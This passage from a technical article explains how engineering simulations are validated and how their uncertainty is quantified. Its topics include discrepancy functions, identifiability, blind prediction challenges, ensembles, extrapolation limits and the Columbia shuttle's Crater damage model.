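The *area validation metric* compares the two sets as distributions. For each temperature T, the analyst plots the fraction of simulated peaks below T and the fraction of measured peaks below T. This gives two staircases rising from 0 to 1, and the metric is the area between them:

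area = ∫ |F_simulated(T) − F_measured(T)| dT

The area is in kelvin. When both sets have the same number of values, it equals the average gap between values paired in sorted order. Here the gaps are 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21 K, so the area is 13 K, the same as the difference between the two sets' averages.

The metric can show a mismatch even when the averages agree. If the analyst raised every simulated value by 13 K, both averages would be 415 K, but the area would still be 4.8 K because the real parts vary twice as much as the simulated ones. This difference in variation matters to anyone concerned about the hottest part in a batch.

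The metric is harder to interpret when there are few measurements. If the team had tested only one part and measured 402 K, the area between that reading and the five original simulations would also be 4.8 K, the smallest area that any single reading could give. Sampling alone can produce a gap, so a nonzero area doesn't prove that the model is wrong.

ASME's V&V 10.1, a worked example for solid mechanics, applies this kind of comparison to a beam clamped at one end. The example assumes or shows that the measurement, input and numerical uncertainties are negligible. *Comparison of the V&V10.1 and V&V20 Modeling Error Quantification Procedures* applies both standards to the same beam and considers how to include the three uncertainties.

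### Testing agreement across a range

A model can also be accurate in some conditions and poor in others, as the flat-slab model was. If most of its tests had been at low heat flux, an average over all of them would have looked good.

*Statistical Validation of Computer Models* (Li, Zhang and Tuo, 2026) presents a test of whether a model agrees with reality over its whole input range. The analyst fits a smooth curve to the gaps between measurement and simulation at the tested conditions, then breaks the curve into waves of different lengths. If the model is right, every wave should have a height of zero apart from noise. The test takes the largest height relative to the noise, with less weight on shorter waves, and calculates how often noise alone would produce a value that large.

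The analyst can then repeat the test on separate parts of the range. She should choose the parts from her knowledge of the system before she looks at the data, and use a stricter threshold for each, because more tests mean more chances of a false alarm. In one simulated trial, Li and colleagues put a discrepancy in one quarter of a two-dimensional input range and generated 200 noisy observations. The test of the whole range detected the discrepancy 23 percent of the time, and the test of that quarter detected it 35 percent of the time. When they doubled the discrepancy, the detection rates rose to 77 and 95 percent.

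They also applied the method to a standard turbulence problem, the mixing layer between two streams of gas moving at different speeds. The simulation predicts how much more slowly this layer thickens as the speeds increase. Using all 32 measurements, the test rejected the model over the whole range with a p-value of 0.0028. If the model were exactly right, noise would produce a discrepancy at least this large about 3 times in 1,000. When the range was split into six subranges, the test rejected the model in the middle four. The two at the ends contained only two measurements each, so the test had little power there.

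Those two results do not amount to validation. According to Li and colleagues, a failure to reject means only that the available data reveal no discrepancy. The bad sensor produced the same kind of pass, but the cause here is too few data.

Plenty of good data can instead lead the test to reject a model that is accurate enough. Wang, Chen and Tsui (2009) had already found a discrepancy in one of the four middle subranges, but they accepted the model there because the error was within their tolerance. Li and colleagues agree that whether a discrepancy matters has to depend on its size, and they suggest a test against a stated tolerance as a natural next step.

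Data used to calibrate a model can't validate it, but they can still provide evidence against it. In one example, a model predicts a machine's output as a straight line and ignores friction, which makes the real output curve slightly. Adjusting the line's slope compensates for most of the friction's effect but can't reproduce the curve. With 50 observations, a test that accounted for this adjustment detected the remaining error 51 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for a test that ignored the adjustment.

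### Blind predictions of fracture

In a blind challenge, the organisers give several teams the same problem and withhold the answer. *The Sandia Fracture Challenge*, by Kramer, Boyce and colleagues, describes three rounds in which Sandia National Laboratories asked teams to predict how a piece of metal would tear.

In 2012, thirteen teams received drawings of a flat steel plate with a slot and several holes, along with data from standard tests of the steel. They had to predict where a crack would start, what path it would take, and the force and the opening of the slot at each stage. Nearly all of them predicted the force at the first crack to within the experimental scatter. Seven did the same for the force at the second crack, but only one predicted how far the slot would have opened by then. The teams' predictions varied much more than the measurements, and none of the teams had checked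 whether its answer changed on a finer grid.

The experiment had a problem too, because three laboratories tested the plates and saw two different crack paths. Most of the plates had holes out of place by more than the permitted 0.05 millimetres, which favoured one path, while plates closer to the drawing tended to follow the other. The teams had simulated the plate as drawn. For the second round, in 2014, Sandia gave the teams measurements of the actual specimens, and the fourteen teams' predictions for a titanium alloy were closer to the test results overall. Few teams stated how uncertain their predictions were.

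The third round, issued in 2016, used a 3D-printed steel bar with internal cavities and drew 21 predictions from 14 institutions. All 21 predicted the correct crack path. Only two stayed within the experimental bounds for force against displacement, but those bounds were the 20th and 80th percentiles of the test results, so about two in five of the real bars also lay outside them at any given point.

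*The Third Sandia Fracture Challenge* suggests that participants did better than in earlier rounds because the models had matured and teams had adopted good practices. That is plausible, and Kramer and colleagues add that teams with experience of earlier rounds did particularly well. But the problem changed each time, and all nineteen bars in the third round cracked in the same way, so participants may have done better because the crack path was easier to predict.

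These challenges test the whole process of making a prediction, including the people who carry it out. Kramer and colleagues found that some participants had misread the questions and others had made clerical errors. An engineering firm that relies on a simulation can make the same mistakes, but in a challenge they make it hard to tell which fracture model is best.

### How far apart are the experts?

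Aircraft designers have organised larger comparisons, not all of them blind. The fifth AIAA High Lift Prediction Workshop, in August 2024, covered wings with the flaps and slats that airliners extend for landing. The workshop's *Introduction* (2024) lists 41 organisations and at least 38 programs. It also shows that the organisers released wind-tunnel data for two of the main configurations in October 2023, so participants could have seen those results months before the workshop.

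The simulations still disagreed widely about the wing's maximum lift before it stalls. The High Lift Prediction Workshop's *Committee Summary* (2024), a preliminary analysis by the organisers, gives the scatter as 2√3 times the standard deviation, which would be the full width of the range if the results were spread evenly. For the usual industrial method, which calculates the average flow and represents the eddies with a turbulence model, the scatter in lift coefficient near maximum lift was 0.47 to 0.67, depending on the configuration. For methods that simulate the larger eddies directly, it was 0.06 to 0.19. By comparison, tests of similar models in two wind tunnels differed by about 0.06.

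Low scatter didn't guarantee accuracy. One family of eddy-simulating methods had its lowest scatter, 0.06, on the wing with slats and flaps but no engine. On that configuration, its median result near maximum lift agreed least with the experiment.

A simpler test case, a plain wing and fuselage with no flaps or slats, helps to explain the spread. The organisers selected results from the industrial method that used the same turbulence model, suitable grids and fully converged solutions. The lift coefficients in these results all fell between 1.076 and 1.080. When the organisers included every result from that method, the range was about five times as wide. Careful verification and a shared model can therefore lead different programs to similar results, at least when the air mostly follows the surface. There were no measurements for this case, so nobody could check whether the results were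 correct.

Separated flow, in which the air breaks away from the surface, causes much of the disagreement. According to the AIAA Drag Prediction Workshop's *AVIATION 2024 Touch Base* (2024), results from different programs in an earlier series of tests agreed at moderate lift but differed significantly at higher angles of attack, and the organisers set up a working group to find out why.

The hill at Virginia Tech was designed to study flow separation. Roy's team and NASA used it for a blind challenge, which Roy (2026) presented in a keynote, *The VT-NASA CFD Turbulence Model Validation Challenge*, at ASME's symposium in May 2026. Participants received the shape of the hill and the tunnel, a family of grids and the boundary conditions. Virginia Tech's *VT-NASA CFD Turbulence Model Validation Challenge* page lists these conditions in detail, including a turbulence level of 0.021 percent in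 the incoming air. The organisers withheld the measured pressures, friction and velocities until the summer of 2024. According to Virginia Tech's announcement, they also required everyone to solve a two-dimensional verification problem, to check separately for programming errors.

Nine organisations submitted 40 sets of results to the challenge, using six programs. Of the 40 sets, 25 used versions of the same turbulence model, but Roy and colleagues still found large variations in the predicted friction on the hill. They suspect that these came from differences between the turbulence models, solutions that hadn't fully converged, difficulty in matching the reference pressure, and the treatment of air as incompressible in two programs. Unconverged solutions are a failure of verification, and a mismatched reference pressure is an error in the set-up. Until the organisers separate the effects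 of these two problems from the rest, they can't tell how much of the spread comes from the turbulence models, which the challenge was meant to test.

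## How are uncertain inputs and errors in the model itself quantified?

For the bolted part, the team estimated the effect of uncertain inputs by combining two percentages by hand. Most programs are too complicated for this because one input can affect the output in several ways. Analysts instead run the program many times with different inputs and see how much the output varies.

### Running the model many times

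*Monte Carlo sampling* starts with a probability distribution for each uncertain input. For the flat slab at 200 kilowatts per square metre, the standard uncertainties are the same as for the bolted part, 1 watt per metre per kelvin for the conductivity and 3 percent for the heat flux. The computer draws a conductivity and a heat flux at random, runs the model, records the peak temperature, and repeats this thousands of times. About 95 percent of the peaks fall between 717 and 786 K, and about 5 percent exceed the limit of 780 K. The single run at the best-guess inputs gave 750 K and could not show how likely the peak was to exceed the limit.

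The analyst can also find out which input matters most. The *Sobol' index* of an input is the share of the output's variance that comes from that input alone:

index = Var(average output for a given value of the input) / Var(output)

An analyst can measure an input's contribution to the output variance by fixing that input at one value, averaging the output over the other inputs, and seeing how much this average changes as the fixed value changes. Here the heat flux accounts for about 59 percent of the variance and the conductivity for about 41 percent, so a better measurement of the heat flux would reduce the output's uncertainty more.

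The accuracy of these estimates depends on the number of runs. With 100 runs, the 5 percent estimate would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points, and with 10,000 runs about 0.2. But if each run takes an hour, 10,000 runs would take more than a year on one computer.

Analysts therefore often fit a *surrogate*, a fast formula that approximates the program's output, and sample from that. For example, running the slab model at conductivities of 38, 40 and 42 gives three temperatures, and a parabola through them predicts the model's result at 39 to within 0.03 K. At 30, far outside the fitted points, the parabola is 9 K too low. *Surrogates for Physics-based and Data-driven Modelling of Parametric Systems* (Giacomini and Díez, 2026) reviews many more elaborate versions. *Polynomial chaos* uses polynomials matched to the distributions of the inputs. A Gaussian process gives a normal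 distribution for the output at every untried point, and the spread of that distribution estimates the surrogate's error. Computing time is still a problem when there are many inputs, because trying three values of each of ten inputs in every combination takes 59,049 runs.

A surrogate reproduces the program's errors, and sampling can't improve the input distributions. If somebody guessed the 3 percent for the heat flux, 10,000 runs won't make that figure more accurate. The statistician O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, complains that applied mathematicians have built good tools for propagating input uncertainty but don't study how to quantify it.

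### Keeping variability and ignorance apart

Sometimes a laboratory can give only bounds for an input. Suppose the heat flux is exactly 200 kilowatts and the conductivity varies from casting to casting with a standard deviation of 1. The laboratory measured an average conductivity of 40, but its instrument could be off by up to 5 percent, so the true average is between 38 and 42. The variation between castings is aleatory, and the uncertainty about the average is epistemic.

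In a nested calculation, an outer loop picks a possible average, and an inner loop samples thousands of castings whose values vary around it. Each pass through the outer loop produces a complete distribution of peak temperatures.

| Average conductivity | Median peak temperature | Share of parts above 780 K |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 774 K | 31% |
| 39 | 762 K | 7% |
| 40 | 750 K | 0.6% |
| 41 | 739 K | 0.02% |
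| 42 | 729 K | 0.0003% |

If the analyst plots each distribution as a curve rising from 0 to 1, the curves fill a band called a *probability box*, or p-box. At any temperature, the top and bottom of the band bound the share of parts that stay below that temperature. The team can conclude only that between 3 in a million and 31 percent of the parts will exceed the 780 K limit.

This answer is discouraging, but the team can use it to decide what to improve. A more consistent foundry would make each curve steeper, and a better instrument would narrow the band. If the laboratory remeasured the average as 40 to within 1 percent, the worst case would fall below 2 percent.

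Many statisticians prefer a single distribution. O'Hagan describes the ideal as a probability distribution for the true real-world value. If the analyst treats every average between 38 and 42 as equally likely and merges the two loops, the chance that a given part overheats is about 5 percent. A manager deciding whether to ship the parts or pay for another measurement can weigh that number against the costs, but can't do the same with a range from nearly zero to 31 percent. The bounds are also a judgement, and the worst case is sensitive to them. If the instrument could be off by 6 percent instead of 5, the worst case would rise from 31 to 46 percent, but the merged figure would rise only from 5 to 7.

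Defenders of the p-box reply that nobody has any evidence that the averages are equally likely. They also object that the merged 5 percent looks the same as a 5 percent that came from testing thousands of castings. Someone who read it that way would expect about 50 hot parts in a batch of 1,000, when there might be almost none, or 300.

A Bayesian can answer much of this objection by keeping the loops separate. With the same equal weighting, she can then report about a 20 percent chance that more than a tenth of the parts will overheat. This result distinguishes a few bad castings from a bad batch, and it seems the most useful for deciding about a batch, provided she also gives the bounds. The remaining dispute is whether she may put probabilities on the average at all when she has only bounds.

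Both camps, however, use an equation with constant conductivity. Even on the hottest curve in the box, only about 2 percent of parts exceed 800 K, the temperature the real part reached.

### A term for what the equation gets wrong

ASME's V&V 20 estimates the model error in one test. To correct predictions at other heat fluxes, or at least to widen them by the right amount, the team needs to know how the error changes with the conditions. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian calibration of computer models*, proposed estimating it as a function:

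observation = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here x stands for the conditions the experimenter sets, such as the heat flux, and η(x, θ) is the model's output under those conditions. The symbol θ stands for the best values of the model's parameters, such as the conductivity, which the analyst doesn't know exactly. The last term, ε, is measurement error, which changes with each repeated measurement.

The new term, δ(x), is the *discrepancy function*, the difference between reality and the model's output at its best parameters. It therefore stays the same when somebody repeats the test but can change with the conditions. If the right conductivity for the slab is 40, δ is 2 K at 40 kW, 11 K at 100 kW and 50 K at 200 kW.

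The shape of the model error δ is unknown beforehand, so Kennedy and O'Hagan gave it a Gaussian process prior, a distribution over curves that expresses the analyst's beliefs before she sees the data. The curves average zero, and the analyst chooses how large they tend to be and how quickly they bend. She then uses the data to update her beliefs about δ and the parameters θ together. Ordinary calibration picks the best-fitting parameters and then treats them as true, whereas this method includes the remaining uncertainty about them in the predictions. Kennedy and O'Hagan applied it to measurements from a release of radiation at Tomsk, in Russia, and to a simulated nuclear accident.

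With this equation, data can't distinguish a wrong parameter value from an error in the model itself. Statisticians call this the *identifiability problem*. For any value of θ, the analyst can make the sum match reality perfectly by defining δ as whatever is left over.

For example, a machine that turns effort x into work has a real output of 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x), and the model is a straight line, θx. The table shows two ways to split the real output.

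| Effort x | Real output | If θ = 0.65, then δ is | If θ = 0.55, then δ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.619 | −0.031 | +0.069 |
| 2 | 1.182 | −0.118 | +0.082 |
| 4 | 2.167 | −0.433 | −0.033 |

Both splits reproduce the machine exactly. A million more measurements would determine the real output at every effort in the tested range but still wouldn't favour 0.65 over 0.55. Only the prior can favour one value over the other. For example, a prior that makes small discrepancies more likely than large ones would favour 0.55, which is wrong.

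### The simple machine

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, used this machine to find out how serious the problem is. The straight-line model leaves out friction and other losses, which reduce the output by 9 percent at an effort of 2 and by 17 percent at an effort of 4. The parameter is a physical quantity, the rate at which the machine would turn effort into work if nothing were lost, and its true value is 0.65.

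The usual approach is to ignore the discrepancy and fit the line to the data. *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) gives the resulting estimates for measurements spread over three ranges of effort, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Number of measurements | Effort 0.1 to 2 | Effort 0.1 to 4 | Effort 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
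| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

More data reduced the calculated uncertainty without correcting the estimate. In the middle column, the true value is 3 standard deviations from the estimate with 11 measurements and more than 6 with 91. In the first column, the estimate from 31 measurements happened to be almost correct, but collecting more moved it away again. The bottom row also suggests a practical check. A physical constant shouldn't depend on the range in which the experimenter tests the machine, so if its estimate drifts from one range to the next, the equation is probably missing something.

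O'Hagan's second example is closer to the metal part. An object in a hot medium warms up and then cools as the medium cools, and the quantity of interest is its peak temperature, whose true value is 12.17. The model has roughly the right shape but the wrong formula for the cooling. Fitted to 91 measurements that stopped well before the peak, it predicted 19.42 with a standard deviation of 1.55. When the measurements extended past the peak, it predicted 11.85 with a standard deviation of 0.08, which is much closer but still 4 standard deviations from the truth. The estimate of the initial heating rate, whose true value is 10, worsened from 10.57 to 12.77, because the model could fit the other quantities only by distorting this one.

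Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan then added a discrepancy function with an ordinary Gaussian-process prior. Predictions within the tested range became accurate and improved with more data. The distribution for the machine's parameter became much wider and no longer grew too narrow as data accumulated, but it still missed the true value of 0.65. The data stopped at an effort of 4, and more measurements within that range didn't improve the prediction for an effort of 6. Wilkinson's *Uncertainty quantification* uses the same machine to argue that adding a Gaussian process to a simulator is an "appealing, but flawed" idea.

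A better prior recovered the true value. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan required the discrepancy and its slope to be zero at zero effort, and the slope to be negative at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. They thus assumed that the losses vanish as the effort approaches zero and grow as the machine works harder. This rules out θ = 0.55, because the discrepancy in the earlier table would then need a slope of 0.1 at zero effort.

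The prior on the discrepancy therefore determined whether the method found the right parameter. A suitable prior is fairly easy to choose when the missing physics is friction, because engineers know that friction reduces output. It is harder to choose when nobody has identified the missing physics. Nuclear TALENT's *Introduction to discrepancy models*, a chapter of course notes for nuclear physicists, warns that knowledge as precise as that used in the 2014 study is often difficult to supply. It proposes a prior based on vaguer knowledge, such as that a theory is more reliable in one range of conditions than in another.

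Another remedy changes what the parameter means. *Model Error Embedding with Orthogonal Gaussian Processes* (2026) notes that estimates from Kennedy and O'Hagan's method depend on the prior even with unlimited data, and lists several modifications. One excludes from the discrepancy any effect that a change in the parameters could produce. For the simple machine, δ then can't contain a straight line through zero, so θ has to be the slope of the best-fitting line, about 0.565 for efforts up to 4. Two analysts with different priors would then agree on θ. This is fine if θ is only adjusted to improve predictions, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know the machine's efficiency without losses.

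### Putting the error inside the equation

A discrepancy term added to one output corrects only that output. Suppose the team learns that the slab model's predicted temperature is 50 K too low at the hot face. They can't work out from this how large the error is halfway through the metal, where they have no sensor. If they instead change the equation so that the conductivity falls as the metal heats up, the model gives the right temperature at the hot face, and they can also see that the old prediction was 11 K too low in the middle.

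In *Quantifying model prediction sensitivity to model-form uncertainty*, Portone, White and Hart (2025) replace a doubtful assumption with a formula that has adjustable parameters, a correction that analysts call an *embedded discrepancy*. They give the parameters distributions that respect known physics, such as the conservation of mass. Both steps can be done before there are any data. They then calculate a Sobol' index for the whole group of parameters, which measures how much of the uncertainty in a prediction comes from the doubtful assumption.

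Portone and colleagues first tested the method on the curve 1 + x + 0.1(x² + x³), using 100 noisy measurements between 0 and 2. A straight-line model gave wrong coefficients and understated their uncertainty. The line that fits this curve best has a slope of about 1.56, although the true coefficient of x is 1, and the model's 95 percent intervals failed to cover the data. Portone and colleagues then added a term c·xᵃ, where c and a are uncertain. No choice of c and a reproduces the true curve exactly, so an ordinary Bayesian update would again understate the uncertainty as data accumulated. They avoided this by treating c and a as random quantities and using the data to estimate the centre and spread of their distributions. The results covered both the true coefficients and the data.

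The harder test case was a contaminant carried by groundwater. Nobody can map every pore in the ground, so the model tracks the average concentration and needs an assumption about how small variations in the water's speed spread the contaminant. That assumption was the doubtful part of the model. The data were 20 concentrations from much more detailed simulations, all at one well and early in the process. The task was to predict the concentration much later and almost three times as far downstream.

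Calibration moved the prediction towards the true value and cut its variance by about 70 percent. But the estimate of where the contaminant had entered the ground was clearly biased, so embedding the error hadn't fully solved the identifiability problem. The corrected model also predicted negative concentrations, which are impossible, in 7 percent of samples before calibration and 2 percent after. The sensitivity analysis showed that, after calibration, most of the uncertainty came from the assumption about spreading and very little from the model's ordinary parameters, so measuring those parameters more precisely would have done little to reduce it.

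That ranking might have depended on the formula chosen for the doubtful part. Portone and colleagues proved that two formulas with similar effects on the output must have similar indices. When they compared two such formulas for the groundwater problem, the indices differed by less than 0.03 on average. This result doesn't cover a formula that leaves out the important behaviour, and their first choice was too rigid to calibrate. The test was also fairly easy, since the "real" data came from an equation of the same general family as the correction.

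Embedding a correction inside the model takes more work than adding one to its output. Someone has to modify the program's code and know enough physics to write a plausible correction, and there is no general method for doing so. The sensitivity analysis often needs at least 100,000 runs, so for a slow program it would probably depend on a surrogate model.

### Widening the error bars instead

*Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (Smyl, 2025) classifies both kinds of discrepancy as explicit treatments, because each represents the error with a separate term. An implicit treatment leaves the model unchanged and enlarges the stated uncertainty to allow for the error.

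One implicit method, *Bayesian approximation error*, is used when a detailed model is too slow and an analyst has to use a coarse one. She runs both at a sample of inputs, records the differences, and adds their mean and spread to the measurement noise when she fits the coarse model to data. According to Smyl, this has reduced errors in medical imaging methods that reconstruct the inside of the body from electrical measurements at its surface. However, the method measures only how far the coarse model departs from the detailed one, so the differences do not include the 50 K if both models assume constant conductivity.

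The enlarged uncertainty usually takes the form of a normal distribution, which can be a poor description of model error. In a review article, Smyl reproduces histograms of the errors in two simulations, one of a stretched steel plate and one of voltages around the edge of a disc. Neither histogram looks normal, so an interval of two standard deviations may contain the error more or less often than 95 percent of the time.

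Another way to get a spread is to run several rival models, a *multi-model ensemble*, and see how far they disagree. This catches assumptions on which the models differ. It misses errors that they share, as a little algebra shows. Write the error of model i as

error = c + eᵢ

where c is common to all the models and eᵢ is its own. When an analyst subtracts one model's answer from another's, c cancels, so the spread contains no information about it. Averaging the models shrinks the individual errors but leaves c untouched. If five teams modelled the slab with constant conductivities of 38, 39, 40, 41 and 42, their answers would run from 729 to 774 K and average about 751 K. The spread of 45 K looks like a cautious allowance for error, yet all five would approve a part that reaches 800 K.

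Models of the same system often share errors because their builders read the same textbooks, borrow each other's code and tune to the same measurements. Close agreement is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, as with one family of methods at the High Lift Prediction Workshop. Weighting the models by how well they fit the data doesn't remove the problem, since the weights only compare the models with each other. An ensemble can also overstate the uncertainty in the physics if some of its models ran on poor grids or hadn't converged.

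Weather forecasters have long known that their ensembles, usually many runs of one model, tend to have too little spread. Smyl describes how they inflate the spread or add random disturbances to the model as it runs. Too small an adjustment leaves the forecast overconfident, while too large a one makes the system disregard the model. Forecasters can check their choice against new weather every day, but the designers of a reactor containment building have no such record to tune against.

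When data are too scarce to estimate the model's discrepancy, mogp-emulator's *Discussion*, part of the documentation for a program that builds surrogates, recommends asking experts for their beliefs about it. The simplest such judgement is a fixed margin. If an experienced engineer had insisted on adding 10 percent to the temperature rise in the slab, the prediction would have gone from 750 to 795 K and the team would have rejected the part. The 45 K margin is slightly smaller than the real error, but it would have led to the right decision.

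A margin like this is easy to apply and covers errors that no one has identified, as long as they are no bigger than the ones the engineer has met before. But nobody else can tell what the 10 percent is meant to cover, or whether it should be larger at 300 kilowatts. Smyl hopes that quantitative estimates of discrepancy will better inform the safety factors used in critical designs. Those estimates would still rest partly on judgement, just as the analysts of the simple machine had to assume that losses grow with effort. But they wrote that assumption down as a condition on a curve, so a colleague could dispute it and further tests could show it was wrong.

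## How far can a simulation be trusted outside the tested conditions?

With a discrepancy function, the model of the simple machine predicted accurately up to an effort of 4, where the data stopped, but not at 6. Engineers often need predictions beyond the data, because they only need a simulation to predict a quantity that nobody has measured under the conditions that matter.

*Interpolation* means predicting between conditions where someone has compared the model with data. If the team has tested the flat metal part at 40 and 100 kilowatts per square metre, a prediction at 70 is an interpolation. It can still be wrong, but the data on either side limit the error as long as the temperature changes smoothly with the heat. With several inputs, it's harder to tell whether a condition is new. Suppose the team tested high heat with cold water and low heat with warm water. High heat with warm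 water would be a new condition, even though each value lies within its tested range.

*Extrapolation* can mean three things. A team may move to new parameter values, such as 200 kilowatts instead of 100, and predict the same quantity as before. It may predict a quantity that nobody has measured, such as the stress around a bolt, from tests that recorded only temperature. Or it may apply the model in a regime where different physics dominates. If the cooling water starts to boil, for example, a film of steam can insulate the metal, and the part gets much hotter than any test with liquid water would suggest. A change of regime is usually the most dangerous, because the earlier tests may contain no sign of it.

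### Doubling the heat

Even a move to new parameter values can mislead a careful analyst. Suppose she tests the flat part at 100 kilowatts, where the model predicts 525 K and the sensor reads 536 K. She lowers the model's conductivity from 40 to about 38 to make them agree. The tuned model then predicts 772 K at 200 kilowatts, 8 K under the limit, but the real part reaches 800 K.

The conductivity of that metal falls slowly. The error can grow quickly when conductivity falls much faster, as it does in the alloy of a second fictitious part. At the tested heat flux, a model with constant conductivity gives a rise of 100 K across the metal, but the team measures 115 K. The analyst lowers the conductivity by 13 percent to match the measurement. In her tuned model the rise is proportional to the heat flux, so doubling the flux doubles the rise to 230 K.

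To find the true rise, let θ be the temperature above that of the cold face, and suppose the conductivity is k₀(1 − βθ), which falls in a straight line as the metal heats up. In steady conditions the same heat flux q crosses every layer, and it equals the conductivity times the temperature gradient:

q = k₀(1 − βθ) × dθ/dx

Integrating across the thickness L gives an equation for the rise at the hot face:

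θ − βθ²/2 = qL/k₀

The right-hand side is the rise that the untuned model predicts, which was 100 K in the test. The measured rise of 115 K therefore determines β:

115 − β × 115²/2 = 100, so β = 30/13,225 ≈ 0.00227 per kelvin

Doubling the heat makes the right-hand side 200 K. Solving the quadratic gives

θ = (1 − √(1 − 2β × 200)) / β ≈ 307 K

The tuned model matched the test perfectly, but at double the heat it is 77 K too low.

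| Heat, relative to the test | Real rise | Tuned model | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 53.2 K | 57.5 K | +4.3 K |
| 1 | 115.0 K | 115.0 K | 0 |
| 1.5 | 191.7 K | 172.5 K | −19.2 K |
| 2 | 306.7 K | 230.0 K | −76.7 K |

Knowing the right equation helps, but the prediction is still sensitive to measurement error. If the sensor were off by 1 K in either direction, the analyst would calculate a different β, and her prediction for double the heat could be anywhere from 292 to 328 K. The tuned model would give 228 to 232 K, a much narrower range but far from the true value. Beyond about 2.2 times the tested heat, the equation has no solution, because the straight-line fall in conductivity would have to reach zero. A real alloy would depart from the straight line before then, or melt.

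### Error bars outside the data

Stated uncertainty may not grow with the error outside the tested conditions. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, compared four ways of putting intervals around a fitted curve. The training data covered only part of the curve, and the methods also had to predict it beyond both ends of that part.

One method was a Gaussian process, and another was a Bayesian neural network, which has probability distributions in place of fixed weights. A third, a repulsive ensemble, trained several networks together and penalised them for being too similar. The last, conformal prediction, set the width of its intervals from a network's errors on data held back from training.

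A 95 percent interval should contain about 95 percent of new observations. Haußmann and colleagues found that, inside the training range, the intervals from all four methods contained close to the right share at this and other confidence levels. When they included points outside the range, the shares were clearly off for all four. They also divided each error by the standard deviation the method gave. These ratios should have a spread of about 1, but outside the training range the spread was larger, so the standard deviations were too small for the actual errors.

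Conformal prediction failed even though it has a mathematical guarantee. In its simplest form, it finds the error that 95 percent of the held-back points don't exceed and uses that as the half-width of every interval. But the guarantee applies only if the new points come from the same distribution as the held-back ones. Suppose the team used it on the original slab model, with many accurate tests between 40 and 100 kilowatts. The model is never more than 11 K off in that range, so the interval would be at most 11 K either way. The interval would be just as narrow at 200 kilowatts, where the model is off by 50 K.

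This toy problem used a single curve, so it can't show how badly the same methods would do on other problems. A Gaussian process might widen its intervals fast enough on another curve. But the analyst sets how fast they widen when she chooses the process, and to choose well she would need to know how the curve behaves where she has no data. Learned weather models have the same difficulty with record-breaking extremes.

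### Columbia and the Crater program

About 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke away from the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. While the seven astronauts were in orbit, NASA relied on an extrapolation by engineers, who tried to estimate the damage with a program called Crater (Columbia Accident Investigation Board, 2003).

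Crater predicted how deeply debris would penetrate the tiles that protected the shuttle from the heat of re-entry. It used a formula fitted to tests, which engineers had adapted from a 1966 equation for damage by tiny meteoroids. For a given kind of tile,

depth ∝ d × (L/d)^0.45 × ρ^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3)

where d, L, ρ and V are the diameter, length, density and speed of the projectile, and V* is the speed it needs to break the tile's coating.

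The experimenters aimed test projectiles of at most 3 cubic inches (about 50 cubic centimetres) at single tiles. Nobody tested larger pieces, because nobody believed one could hit the shuttle. The engineers' largest estimate for the foam that hit Columbia was 1,920 cubic inches, or 640 times the volume of the largest test piece. The board's best estimate was 1,200 cubic inches (about 20 litres), or 400 times that volume.

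The foam's speed, density and ratio of length to diameter were all within the formula's validated limits, but its diameter was 6 inches and the limit was 2 inches. If the other terms stay the same, the depth the formula predicts is proportional to the diameter, and nobody had tested whether this holds for anything that large.

Crater predicted that the foam would penetrate deeper than the thickness of the tiles, which would have exposed the aluminium underneath to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted the result for two reasons. In the tests with small projectiles, Crater had predicted deeper damage than occurred, so they considered it conservative. It also did not account for a denser, much stronger layer at the bottom of each tile.

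The dense layer was a sound reason to expect less damage, although it didn't establish how much less. Crater's record of overpredicting damage was poor evidence for this, because it came from the same small projectiles. The tuned model of the second alloy also looks conservative at half the tested heat, where it overpredicts the temperature rise by 4 K, but at double the tested heat it underpredicts the rise by 77 K.

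The engineer who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had reservations about applying it to this foam, but didn't consult the more experienced team in California. The engineers told their superiors about the difference in size, but put it at the bottom of a briefing slide whose title began "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism".

The leading edge of the wing was made of a different material, reinforced carbon-carbon, for which the engineers used a similar formula. This formula was calibrated with 1984 tests that used ice cylinders about 2 centimetres wide and 10 centimetres long, and it was meant to help designers decide how thick the panels should be. It predicted penetration at impact angles above 15 degrees. In one of the scenarios for the foam's path, the foam hit the leading edge at 21 degrees.

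Foam is less dense than ice, so the analysts judged that it wouldn't penetrate at angles up to 21 degrees. This qualitative judgement made some engineers uncomfortable, but nobody analysed the leading edge again or fully explained the assumptions to the mission's managers. Pictures of the wing in orbit could have replaced some of the guesswork with data. The board counted three requests for pictures, but managers decided not to pursue them. Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

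After the accident, investigators used a gas gun to fire foam at panels from other shuttles. A block weighing about 0.76 kilograms cracked the first carbon panel they tested. They next fired at panel 8, where the evidence placed the strike on Columbia. Spaceflight Now's *Detailed failure scenario released by Columbia board* (2003) dates this test to 7 July. The foam hit at 237 metres per second and made a hole about 41 by 43 centimetres. The impact angle was 25 degrees, slightly steeper than in the engineers' scenario, partly to allow for the foam's spin. The test therefore couldn't reproduce the damage to Columbia exactly, but it showed that such a strike could break through the wing.

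Tests on a tile-covered landing gear door had found insignificant damage at angles below 20 degrees. The engineers may therefore have been right about the tiles, even though some of their evidence was weak. They were wrong about the leading edge. Both formulas had indicated possible danger, and the analysts discounted both results. The formulas were still untrustworthy outside their limits, where they could just as easily have underestimated the damage. The board found Crater inadequate and recommended physics-based models. NASA later wrote a standard for models and simulations.

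### When extrapolation can be defended

*Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues, 2014) explains why a physics-based model should extrapolate better than a fitted formula, based on how such models are built. Many physics-based models combine a law that nobody doubts, such as the conservation of energy, with a less reliable component, such as a formula for conductivity, which the paper calls an *embedded model*.

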